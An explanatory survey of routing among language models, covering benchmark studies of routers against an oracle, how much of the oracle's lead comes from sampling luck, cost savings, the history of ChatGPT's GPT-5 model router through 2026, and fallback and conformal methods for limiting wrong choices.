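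### How much of the gap routers close

Li and colleagues tested routers on 20 small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 15 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, logic, knowledge and emotion recognition. They trained each router on 70% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy across the benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
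| Random choice | 48.8% | −81% |
| RouterDC | 61.3% | −28% |
| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | 68.0% | 0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% | 10% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% | 14% |
| Model-SAT | 71.9% | 16% |
| Avengers | 71.9% | 17% |
| Best model for each benchmark | 73.1% | 22% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 100% |

Li and colleagues picked the best single model after seeing the results, but this hardly matters here because Qwen3-8B was almost three points ahead of the next model.

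Avengers, the best router, is also one of the simplest. It sorts the training prompts into 64 clusters by their embeddings and sends each new prompt to the model that did best on its cluster, much as ISAC chooses solvers. Model-SAT scored almost the same but has about 14 billion trainable parameters. Better embeddings made little difference, as Avengers lost less than a point when Li and colleagues replaced an embedding model of 7 billion parameters with one of 23 million.

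No router did as well as using the best model for each benchmark, a method that considers only which benchmark a prompt came from. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the gain from routing comes from broad distinctions, such as telling mathematics from programming. Selectors in black-box optimisation similarly gained by recognising the function.

The routers did worst on the questions where the choice of model mattered most. For each of 410 test questions, at most three of the 20 models were right. Choosing a model at random would give the right answer to at most 15% of these questions, and Avengers answered 24.6% of them correctly.

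In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routers on five collections of prompts and found the same pattern. On average, the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points. A nearest-neighbour router scored 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the best router. Even the best combinations of router and embedding were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

Some pairs of leading routers had similar scores even though they chose different models for up to 70% of the prompts, because each gained about as many correct answers from these differences as it lost. Prompts that only a few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each collection but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

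To see whether more training would help, Lu, Zhang and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 prompts to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and trained it together with the router. The table gives the average gain for eight routers over their starting 68.14%.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Larger embedding model | 0.13 |
| Training the embedding model too | 0.42 |
| 13 times as many prompts | 0.47 |
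| More prompts and training the embedding model | 1.19 |
| All three | 1.24 |

Together, the three changes removed about 9% of the distance to the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router that used the same extra prompts and the larger embedding model, but did not train that model, also reached 69.38%, the average of the eight.

Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, ask whether a router can learn anything from a given set of prompts and models. They audited 66 models on four benchmarks, using ridge regression to predict each model's score from the prompt's embeddings, much as early SATzilla predicted running times. The results are averages over 30 random splits. The third column gives the share of the 66 models that tied for the best score on a typical prompt.

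| Benchmark | Best single model | Models tied for best | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 72.2% | 36% | 8.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 80.3% | 55% | −13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 90.3% | 76% | −14.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 95.1% | 88% | −32.4% |

Always using the best single model would have been better on three of the four benchmarks. The 32.4% loss on IFEval is only about 1.6 points, because it is a share of the oracle's lead, which can be at most 4.9 points there. The gain on Omni-MATH is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

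The oracle's lead was about 20 points on both GPQA and Omni-MATH, so it alone does not explain these results. But Omni-MATH gives partial credit, so fewer models tie, and 8.4% of its prompts have a single best model, compared with 1.1% on GPQA. Ties also make it misleading to count how often a router picks the model labeled best. If 36 models tie and the benchmark labels one of them at random as the best, a router that always picks one of the 36 loses no points but matches the label only once in 36 times on average.

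### What the prompt can reveal

A low share of the gap closed can mean that the router is poor, or that nothing it sees would allow a better choice. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, separate these possibilities. Let $R_m$ be 1 if model $m$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $Z$ be what the router sees, such as the prompt's embedding. They define four accuracies:

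- $p^\star = \max_m P(R_m = 1)$ is the accuracy of the best single model.
- $q_\Pi$ is the accuracy of the best rule among those tested, which include always using any one of the models.
- $q_Z = \mathbb{E}\,[\max_m P(R_m = 1 \mid Z)]$ is the accuracy of the best possible rule that sees only $Z$.
- $q = P(\text{at least one model is right})$ is the accuracy of the oracle.

These always satisfy

$$p^\star \le q_\Pi \le q_Z \le q.$$

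The last inequality holds because, among prompts that look the same to the router, no single model can be right on more prompts than the number on which at least one model is right. A trained router can still score below $p^\star$, as the audit found on three benchmarks.

Suppose a router can distinguish only two types of prompt, which are equally common, and has two models to choose from.

| Prompt type | A is right | B is right | At least one is right |
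|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Second | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 90% |

The best single model, B, scores 70%. The best possible router uses A for the first type and B for the second, and scores 75%. A trained router that recognises the type 80% of the time scores 71%. The oracle scores 20 points more than B, but a router can gain at most 5 of those points with the information it has. The trained router gains 1 point, which is 5% of the gap between B and the oracle but a fifth of what a router could gain.

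Shihab and colleagues measured the two ends of this scale with eight small models. Their baseline is the best model for each benchmark, so a router that only recognises which benchmark a question came from cannot beat it.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9% |
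| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 8% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 8% |

Each benchmark had only 200 or 300 questions. Shihab and colleagues computed confidence intervals for eleven rules, allowing for having picked both the best model and the best rule after seeing the results. On all four benchmarks, the interval for the best rule's gain included zero, so the data do not establish that any of the eleven beats the best single model. The intervals for the oracle's remaining lead excluded zero on all four.

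The middle quantity, $q_Z$, is still unknown for real prompts. A router's failure shows only that its method failed, and Shihab and colleagues warn against concluding that the prompt contains no useful information. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the full text of the prompt determines whether it will be right, so $q_Z$ equals $q$ in principle. But predicting this from the text may take as much computation as running the model. An embedding discards some of the text, and randomness in the answers lowers the limit further.

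### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

Routing benchmarks often record one answer per model and count a prompt as solved by the oracle if any of these answers is right. Some answers are right by luck, which can inflate the oracle's score, as happened with randomised SAT solvers.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, a paper from July, separates luck from real differences between models. Let $p_{im}$ be the probability that model $m$ answers prompt $i$ correctly. A router that has to commit to one model can do no better than the highest of these probabilities. If the models' answers are independent, the difference between the usual oracle and this limit is

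$$\Bigl[1 - \prod_m (1 - p_{im})\Bigr] - \max_m p_{im}.$$

With ten models that each have a 10% chance of being right, the oracle scores 65%, but no router could score more than 10%.

Chen estimated the probabilities from 30 answers per prompt by each of 11 small open models. The difference was 0.37 points on GSM8K, 3.54 on MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and 5.10 on GPQA-Diamond. These figures assume independence. Without that assumption, and with the same probabilities, the difference could be anywhere from zero to 0.47 points on GSM8K, zero to 4.79 on MATH-500 and zero to 7.74 on GPQA-Diamond.

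Luck matters less when the models are stronger. In November, Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, repeated the measurement on MATH-500 with Llama-3.3-70B and two reasoning models, Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super. The reasoning models each solved 96.1% of the problems. Luck accounted for 0.22 to 0.59 points of the oracle's lead, depending on which of the three models were in the portfolio. With all three, the oracle led the best single model by 1.86 points, of which 1.27 came from choosing the right model and 0.59, about a third, from luck. The 1.27 is probably slightly too high, because Chen picked the best model for each problem from the same 30 answers used to score it.

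Asking Nemotron Nano three times gave at least one correct answer about as often as asking each of the three models once, so in this portfolio the variety of models added almost nothing beyond repetition. If the benchmark had recorded only one answer per model, the oracle's score would have been between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answers those were.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues attribute less of the oracle's lead to luck. They collected ten answers from each of nine models on 5,000 prompts and counted a model as right on a prompt if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and it kept about 93% of its lead over the best router.

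The results conflict less than the figures "a third" and "7%" imply. A one-point loss is within the range of Chen's results, and it is a small share here because the oracle led by about 14 points. Chen's percentage is also measured from the best single model, while the other is measured from the best router.

A majority vote also scores each prompt as solved or unsolved, while Chen's limit uses the best model's probability of being right. If that model is right 60% of the time, the vote usually gives the prompt 1 instead of 0.6, and if it is right 40% of the time, the vote usually gives 0 instead of 0.4. These errors partly cancel, but the 93% is not an estimate of what a perfect router could gain.

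Luck in sampling is probably a minor part of the oracle's lead on a broad mixture of prompts. But a model can make the same guess every time, and asking it ten times would not reveal that it was guessing. If eight models guessed independently on questions with four options, an oracle would score 90%, close to the 91.3% that Shihab and colleagues measured on MMLU. Real models do much better than guessing on most questions, but on the ones they don't know, a router has little chance of predicting which model will happen to choose the right option.

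### What routing saves

The case for routing is stronger when the aim is to save money. Ties between models make it hard to gain accuracy, but they also mean that a cheap model often does as well as an expensive one. Li and colleagues tested this with 13 leading models of 2025 on ten harder benchmarks. The costs in the table cover all the test questions. Avengers-Pro is a version of Avengers with an adjustable balance between accuracy and price.

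| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $7 | −52% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 | −32% |
| GPT-5 alone (best single model) | 66.0% | $126 | 0% |
| Avengers-Pro, cheaper setting | 66.2% | $87 | 1% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 | 9% |
| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6% | $124 | 13% |
| Oracle, using the cheapest correct model | 85.7% | $23 | 100% |

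At its best setting, Avengers-Pro matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Li and colleagues found this setting by looking at the test results, so someone who has to choose in advance may save less. A more cautious setting was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5 and saved 24%. Newer models have different prices, so routing among them could save more or less.

FrugalGPT, choosing between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, cost less than half as much as GPT-5 alone but was six points less accurate. Its judge worked much better on some benchmarks than on others. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it sent enough prompts to GPT-5 to score 23.9%, close to GPT-5's own 26.6%. On GPQA it kept most of Qwen3-235B's answers and scored 59.7%, compared with GPT-5's 84.3%. Avengers-Pro matched FrugalGPT's overall accuracy for $11, though it had 13 models to choose from. Li and colleagues used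 FrugalGPT's default starting threshold, and other settings might have done better.

RouteLLM, choosing between the same two models, saved 11% and gained 1.7 points. Its accuracy was within 0.6 points of GPT-5's on eight of the ten benchmarks. Almost all of its gain came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests.

Shihab and colleagues also found savings with their small models, where every cost-aware method they tested gained a little accuracy at 62% to 78% of the reference cost. Choosing between routers matters less here too. When Lu, Zhang and colleagues scored routers on a mix of accuracy and price, the top five again had nearly equal scores.

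Average prices don't show when a few answers use far more computation than the rest. In Chen's November experiment, six of the 15,000 answers from Llama-3.3-70B reached the limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments). If computation grows with the square of an answer's length, as it can, these six accounted for 60% of the model's total. Across all three models, most answers that reached the limit were stuck in repetition. As with the heavy-tailed solvers of the 1990s, a limit on each run can prevent most of this waste.

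Most routers ignore waiting time. Li and colleagues estimate that two models with similar accuracy and price took 32 and 262 seconds on the same benchmark of tool-use tasks.

### Unfamiliar tasks and favourite models

In the experiments of Li and colleagues and of Lu, Zhang and colleagues, the training and test prompts came from the same benchmarks. Such experiments correspond to leave-instance-out tests in black-box optimisation, and a router can do well in them by recognising which benchmark a prompt comes from. There is much less evidence on how routers perform on unfamiliar tasks.

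Li and colleagues trained the academic routers on questions from each benchmark but had to use OpenRouter's commercial automatic router without training it. On the nine benchmarks it could run, OpenRouter's router averaged 49.7%, while GPT-5, one of the models it could choose, averaged 65.6% on its own. The result is a reason to test a router on one's own prompts before buying it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar tasks, because OpenRouter's portfolio was different and its router may have given more weight to price.

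A router can also work without training prompts. In *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a description of each available model and sends the prompt to the one that seems best suited. With four models drawn at random from a pool of ten, this method scored 50.5% on GSM8K and 48.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the single best model scored 65.6% and 59.3%. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, routing scored 51.7% and the single best model 47.0%. With four models chosen for their very different descriptions, routing scores rose to 63.4%, 60.0% and 57.7% on the three benchmarks. The method works only if the descriptions are accurate and the portfolio is well chosen.

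A router can guard against doubtful choices by falling back on the best single model. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues tested whether the threshold for doing so carries over from one benchmark to another. None of their six comparisons was statistically significant after correction, so they draw no general conclusion and treat such thresholds as specific to each data set.

Routers also tend to send most prompts to a few models. Lu, Zhang and colleagues found that routers chose the model with the best overall record far more often than any other, even on hard prompts, where correct answers were spread much more evenly across the portfolio. They cite Lai and Ye's *When Routing Collapses* (2026), which found that trained routers tend to end up using a small set of models.

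In the detailed results for RouterBench, one of the five collections, the routers IRT-Router and TagRouter both scored exactly 80.27%, the first with four of six embedding models and the second with three. Most likely, both sent every prompt to the same model. If that was the best single model, as the oracle's reported lead suggests, then nearest neighbours, the best method on RouterBench at 80.39%, closed only about 1% of the gap to the oracle.

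Many black-box selectors also settled on one solver, probably because that was likewise the safest prediction when exceptions were hard to recognise. With language models, settling on one model also eliminates the savings if that model is the most expensive.

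## ChatGPT's model router

In August 2025, OpenAI built a router into ChatGPT and made it the default for all logged-in users. By late September, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The router is the best-documented case of a selector in mass use, although OpenAI withdrew most of it over the following 13 months.

### What the router chose between

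The router was part of GPT-5, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes as a system with two main models. A fast model answered most prompts, and a slower reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before replying, answered the harder ones. When a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models replaced them.

GPT-5 replaced five older models that users had chosen from a menu. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

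The router based its choice on the type of conversation, how complex the prompt was, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

Such data are less complete than the tables in ASlib, which contain the result of every solver on every instance. In daily use, only one model usually answers each prompt, so nobody learns how the other would have done. A user who switches to the reasoning model provides a hint, but there is no such hint when a user accepts a wrong answer from the fast model.

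OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's safety tests, reports that without web access, the fast model correctly answered 46% of the factual questions in SimpleQA and the reasoning model 55%. Therefore, on at least 9% of the questions, only the reasoning model was right. A perfect router could have matched the reasoning model's score by sending it 9% of the questions and the rest to the fast model, while a router that picked 9% at random would have scored less than 47%.

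The choice of model also affected safety. OpenAI tested both models on prompts about non-violent crime, using known tricks for getting past refusals. The fast model gave an unsafe answer 6.6% of the time and the reasoning model 0.5%.

On tests like these, the fast model's only advantages are speed and price. A user who cared only about accuracy would probably have done best to use the reasoning model for everything. The router's main job was to decide when a better answer was worth the extra time and computation.

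### The launch-day failure

The router broke on the day of the launch. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of service "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Only the choice between the models had changed. Altman did not describe what happened to prompts during the outage, but the fast model most likely answered many that the router would have sent to the reasoning model.

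The outage explains only some of the complaints that followed. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that users posted examples of simple mistakes in mathematics and geography, but also that they missed older models such as GPT-4o. Developers also complained of worse performance, according to Goldman. The router cannot have caused this for those who used OpenAI's API, because they had direct access to the reasoning model.

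Some users objected to the lack of control. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman he suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one prompt to different models and combined answers that contradicted each other, but he could not confirm this. In its description, OpenAI says only that the router chooses which model to use.

Altman promised changes to the router's decision boundary, which determines whether a prompt goes to the fast model or the reasoning model. Moving this boundary can send more prompts to the reasoning model, but it does not make the router better at telling hard prompts from easy ones. Altman did not specify what OpenAI had changed. He also said ChatGPT would show more clearly which model was answering and make it easier to request reasoning manually.

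On 12 August, OpenAI added Auto (which used the router), Fast and Thinking modes, and put GPT-4o back on the menu for all paying users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* comments that the router had only shifted the complexity, because users had to step in when it chose badly. In September, less than six weeks after the launch, ChatGPT again had a menu with many options after OpenAI let subscribers choose how long the reasoning model should think. The Plus plan had two levels and the more expensive Pro plan had four.

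### How much people used reasoning

Three days after the launch, Altman reported that the share of people using a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) saw the earlier figures as a sign of how few people had used the old menu to switch from the default, GPT-4o. This is a good argument for automatic selection.

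The figures count users rather than prompts, so someone who received one answer from the reasoning model in a day counts as much as someone who used it for every prompt. They also combine users whom the router sent to the reasoning model with those who selected it themselves, and they don't measure whether the answers improved.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any measure of how well the router chose. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture among the details that OpenAI did not disclose. To calculate the gap closed, someone would have to run both models on a sample of real prompts, score all the answers, and decide how much to deduct for waiting time and computation. Outsiders have neither the prompts nor a record of the router's choices, so they cannot compare its performance with that of the routers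 tested on benchmarks.

### Removal for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now received answers from GPT-5.2 Instant, the new fast model, unless they selected Thinking from a menu.

OpenAI's release note gives "to maximize choice" as the reason. But it also says these users could "still" select Thinking, which implies the option already existed. If so, the change removed the automatic option without adding a new one.

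The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises a WIRED report in which OpenAI gave a more informative reason. The company said feedback had shown that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return for them once the technology improved. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because the reasoning model could take minutes to answer.

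Press coverage added cost as a third explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* presents the change as a way to save money, and The Decoder also points to the expense of sending more prompts to reasoning models. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not give it.

OpenAI's statement to WIRED and the source's account are compatible, since a dislike of waiting would explain both. The router may have been good at recognising which prompts would benefit from reasoning but still have sent too many of them to the slower model for these users. OpenAI did not list waiting time among the router's training data, although users' preferences may partly reflect it. The router's removal is therefore weak evidence about how well it could tell hard prompts from easy ones.

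### Conversations that show distress

By early October 2025, OpenAI was also using the router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those where the user seemed acutely distressed, to a reasoning model.

On 3 October, the router began sending these conversations to the fast model, by then called GPT-5 Instant, even when the user had selected a different non-reasoning model. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts and reported that it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. It also answers more quickly. ChatGPT would still tell users which model was active if they asked.

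The Decoder reports that the removal in December also ended this routing for free and Go users. OpenAI justified the change by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks. With one model answering by default, a router can no longer fail to detect a user's distress, but the user depends entirely on how well that model responds.

In September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers but said ChatGPT could still switch "for safety purposes". The announcement does not specify which conversations trigger a switch or which model then answers.

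### Automatic choice in late 2026

OpenAI phased out ordinary routing for paying users. In November 2025, it gave the fast model, then GPT-5.1 Instant, the ability to reason briefly about harder questions, which moved part of the router's decision into the model. In March 2026, Auto became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", which was on by default, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model*. OpenAI removed the setting for Plus and Pro subscribers on 14 September.

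Companies and universities have different arrangements, which OpenAI describes in *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. The table is current as of the start of December 2026.

| Plan | Does ChatGPT add reasoning automatically? |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | No, since December 2025 |
| Plus and Pro | No, since September 2026 |
| Business | Yes, and a setting controls it |
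| Enterprise and Edu | No, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing |

On the Business plan, automatic reasoning can use up a person's reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows Instant.

ChatGPT subscribers decide when to use more reasoning by picking a thinking level, from Instant upwards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. If they select GPT-6, GPT-6 Sol answers at every level except the highest, Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra. They are then mostly choosing between settings of one model, like configurations of a single SAT solver.

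Free and Go users have a Think button for harder questions. OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which model these users get. The October release notes list GPT-6 Luna, while the help page, updated in December, lists GPT-5.6 Luna whether or not they use the button.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it planned to merge the system's models into one. GPT-6 Sol comes close, but the user sets the level of reasoning. In August 2025, Robert Nishihara of the software company Anyscale told Goldman that routing would last, because a company can upgrade one model in a portfolio without retraining the rest. Aiden Chaoyang He of the AI company TensorOpera expected developers to alternate between combining specialised models and merging them. ChatGPT's history so far fits the second prediction better.

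Choosing a level by hand does not guarantee a fixed amount of reasoning. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two levels because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also unintentionally shortened a third, Extended, and did not restore it until 4 February. As on launch day, users could get worse answers than before from the same model.

Some automatic choices also remain outside the menu:

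- **Fast answers**, introduced in April 2026, gives a quicker reply to common factual questions when ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready. It ignores the user's past chats, and users can turn it off.
- **Voice** has been able since September 2026 to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when it needs to search or work through a harder question. The user chooses the model in advance, but the system decides when to use it.
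- **Usage limits** can trigger a switch. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro get GPT-5.6 at the Medium level. This is a fixed rule that takes no account of the prompt.

Fast answers and Voice still have to assess each question, as the router did. Fast answers also resembles a cascade, because it uses the route that needs less computation only when confidence is high.

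There is less public information about other companies' consumer products. TechRadar likens ChatGPT's simplified menu to the one in Google's Gemini, which suggests that Gemini users also choose a model themselves, though Gemini could still switch models automatically behind the menu, as ChatGPT did in Auto mode. Outside the large AI companies, OpenRouter offers a commercial automatic router, which did much worse than GPT-5 alone in the tests by Li and colleagues.

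## What a wrong choice costs and how to limit it

A system that selects among solvers can fail even when its portfolio contains a solver that would have succeeded, as ChatGPT probably did on many prompts during its launch-day outage. Suppose at least one solver succeeds on a share $q$ of the instances, and on those instances the selector picks a successful one with probability $s$. The system then succeeds with probability $qs$. If the single best solver succeeds with probability $p$, selection does better only when

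$$s > \frac{p}{q}.$$

In the audit of 66 language models by Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, the best single model answered 80.3% of the GPQA science questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 99.6%. To beat the best model, a router has to pick a correct model for more than 80.6% of the questions that at least one model got right. Random picking would do this for about 52% of them. The audited router did it for about 78%, so it did worse than the best model, even though a perfect router would have beaten that model by 19 points.

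The threshold is high because the best model makes few errors that another model could correct. Out of 100 questions, it gets about 80 right, and some other model is right on only 19 of the rest. A router that departs from the best model therefore has many more chances to lose a correct answer than to gain one. On MMLU-Pro, where the best model scores 90.3%, the threshold is 90.8%.

### Wasted time and wrong answers

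Some failures are much easier to recover from than others. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment for a SAT formula by substituting it into the formula. When a solver reports that no such assignment exists, it can produce a proof for a separate program to check. A bad choice of SAT solver therefore mainly wastes time, because the user knows that the formula is still unsolved and can try another solver.

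A wrong answer from a language model often looks just like a right one, so nothing prompts the user to try a second model, and the user carries the error into their next step.

Adding an unsound solver, one that sometimes gives a wrong answer instead of none, can make a portfolio less reliable. In software verification, for example, a tool tries to establish whether a program can ever reach an error. Suppose a sound tool settles 80 of 100 programs and times out on the rest. A second tool answers within seconds on all 100, but five of its answers are wrong. If a portfolio runs both and returns the first answer, it gives 95 right answers instead of 80. But users could rely on all 80 of the sound tool's answers, whereas five of the portfolio's 100 are wrong and users can't tell which.

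SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, awards a tool 2 points for correctly reporting that a program is safe and deducts 32 for doing so wrongly, so one wrong report cancels out 16 correct ones.

A selector runs only one of the tools, but it may learn to choose the unsound one. If the training data record only running times, a quick wrong answer looks the same as a quick correct one. The problem doesn't show up in the oracle's score either, because an oracle never picks a solver that gives a wrong answer on the instance. The remedies are to check answers before accepting them or, where that is impossible, to penalize wrong answers much more than timeouts in the training data.

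### Falling back on the single best solver

A selector can limit its mistakes by using the single best solver whenever its prediction is uncertain. SATzilla's backup solver was an early example of a fallback, but it ran when SATzilla could not compute the features rather than when predictions were uncertain.

Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues tested such a fallback in their audit. The table shows how many points each method fell short of the oracle on average, so lower is better. The last column is approximate because it combines figures from two of their analyses.

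| Benchmark | Router always chooses | Router may fall back | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 22.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| IFEval | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19.4 | 20.9 | 21.0 |

The fallback moved the router towards the best single model on all four benchmarks. This improved results on the three where the router had been behind that model and worsened them on Omni-MATH, where the router had been ahead. On GPQA, the fallback raised $s$ from about 78% to 79%, still short of the 80.6% needed.

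These differences between the two kinds of routing remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. However, the 30 training-test splits reuse the same prompts, and none of the audit's main results remained significant under a stricter test that accounts for this reuse. No version of the router significantly outperformed the best single model on any benchmark.

If the fallback is too cautious, the selector always chooses the single best solver, which is safe but gains nothing. Setting the threshold well requires knowing whether choosing a different solver improves performance on the instances at hand. *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (2026) measures the average gain over the single best solver on the instances where the selector chose a different one. The best combination of features gave a positive gain on new instances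 of known functions. On unfamiliar functions, scored by relative running time, the selectors did worse on average than the single best solver when they chose a different one.

A selector's confidence also has to be a good guide to whether its choices are correct. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes settings where raising the confidence required to act steadily improves results from settings where it can do harm. With such a threshold, a selector that is most confident on the instances it misjudges would keep its worst choices and discard better ones.

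Under distribution shift, the fallback itself may be poor. In the 2018 planning competition, the planner that had been best in training was only slightly better than a random choice.

### Recognising unfamiliar instances

A selector can also check whether a new instance resembles its training data, regardless of how confident it is in its choice. One simple method measures the distance from the new instance's features to those of the nearest training instances, and flags the instance if that distance is larger than for 95% of held-out instances of the same kind as the training data.

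By design, this check raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar instances, and on those the system loses whatever the selector would have gained. Suppose one instance in ten is unfamiliar and the check catches 80% of those. Out of 1,000 instances, it flags 80 unfamiliar and 45 familiar ones, so more than a third of the alarms are false.

Such a check would probably flag most of the robot and drone problems described earlier, but it could miss the stretched functions in the Rubber Ruler Test. It also doesn't identify which solver would do better, so the system still needs a fallback, time to try several solvers, or a person to take over.

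### Conformal selection

Conformal methods use instances with known results, called the calibration set, to choose a threshold that guarantees a certain error rate. *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. It selects a set of models instead of one, and keeps the probability that the set contains no correct model at or below a chosen level $\alpha$.

A router first scores every model on $n$ calibration prompts. A looser threshold admits more models, so fewer prompts are left without a correct one. If $m$ is the number of calibration prompts left without one, RACER uses the strictest threshold for which

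$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 10\%$, at most 99 of them may be left without a correct model. The guarantee holds because a new prompt of the same kind is equally likely to take any place when it and the 999 calibration prompts are ranked by how loose a threshold they need. It doesn't depend on how good the router is, but a poor router needs larger sets.

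RACER adds the option "none of them" and counts it as correct for prompts that no model can answer. If the set contains only this option, the system abstains. Otherwise, it runs every model in the set and combines their answers by vote, which can take more computation than running a single model.

The guarantee covers the set of models, not the final answer. A set with one correct model and two wrong ones satisfies it, even if the wrong answer wins the vote. When no model can answer the question, a set that contains "none of them" along with some models also satisfies it, even though the system still gives an answer.

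Hao and colleagues tested RACER with seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Its best version averaged 62.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best single model. Much of this gain came from the underlying router, RouterDC, which scored 60.9% without RACER. Using the best model for each benchmark would also have given an average of 62.1%.

RACER was up to 4.5 points more accurate than a vote among all seven models, and in some settings it made less than half as many calls. Leaving models out can improve accuracy as well as save money, because weak models can outvote strong ones.

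Conformal thresholds can also control a cascade. *RouteNLP* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty about its answer as one minus the probability the model gave each token, averaged over all tokens. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a more expensive model takes over. *RouteNLP* sets the threshold from 500 calibration examples for each task and cascade level, aiming to keep the probability of accepting a poor answer at or below 5%.

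This 5% is an average over prompts, so the guarantee would still hold if the error rate were 1% on nine tenths of the prompts and 41% on the rest. The guarantee fails under distribution shift, so *RouteNLP* recommends using the thresholds only as a starting point and monitoring the system in use.

An error guarantee that holds for each stage of a cascade may not hold for the whole cascade. If each of three stages has a 5% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the chance that the cascade accepts one could be as high as 15%. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses this problem.

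Calibration also can't make up for prompts that every model gets wrong. If every model is wrong on the same 20% of prompts, a system that may give wrong answers to at most 5% of all prompts has to abstain on at least 15%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a general lower bound on abstention and identifies cases in which certification is impossible.

### Watching a run

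A selector can also correct a choice after the solver has started. In the four-instance table of the opening section, selector ACAA closes only 13% of the gap because it runs A on the fourth instance until time runs out. A needs at most 20 seconds on the instances it can solve, so a system that switches from A to C after 20 seconds loses none of them. It solves the fourth instance after 50 seconds and closes 98% of the gap. This cutoff is fitted to these four instances, and one used in practice would have to come from other data.

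More elaborate systems monitor the run's progress. *To Race or Not to Race?* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) tests one such system with SCIP, a mixed integer programming solver. SCIP's running time on the same instance can vary widely with its random seed, so running several copies with different seeds sometimes helps, but it usually wastes processor time.

SCIP first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. A controller then calculates what share of the variables outside the current solution's basis could change slightly without affecting the solution's value. If the share is at least 25%, the controller starts three more copies of SCIP with different seeds, while the original run continues undisturbed. The table shows the results on 130 instances with a two-hour limit.

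| Method | Instances solved | Average processor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 73 | 3,589 |
| Four copies from the start | 73 | 14,892 |
| Controller decides | 77 | 8,488 |

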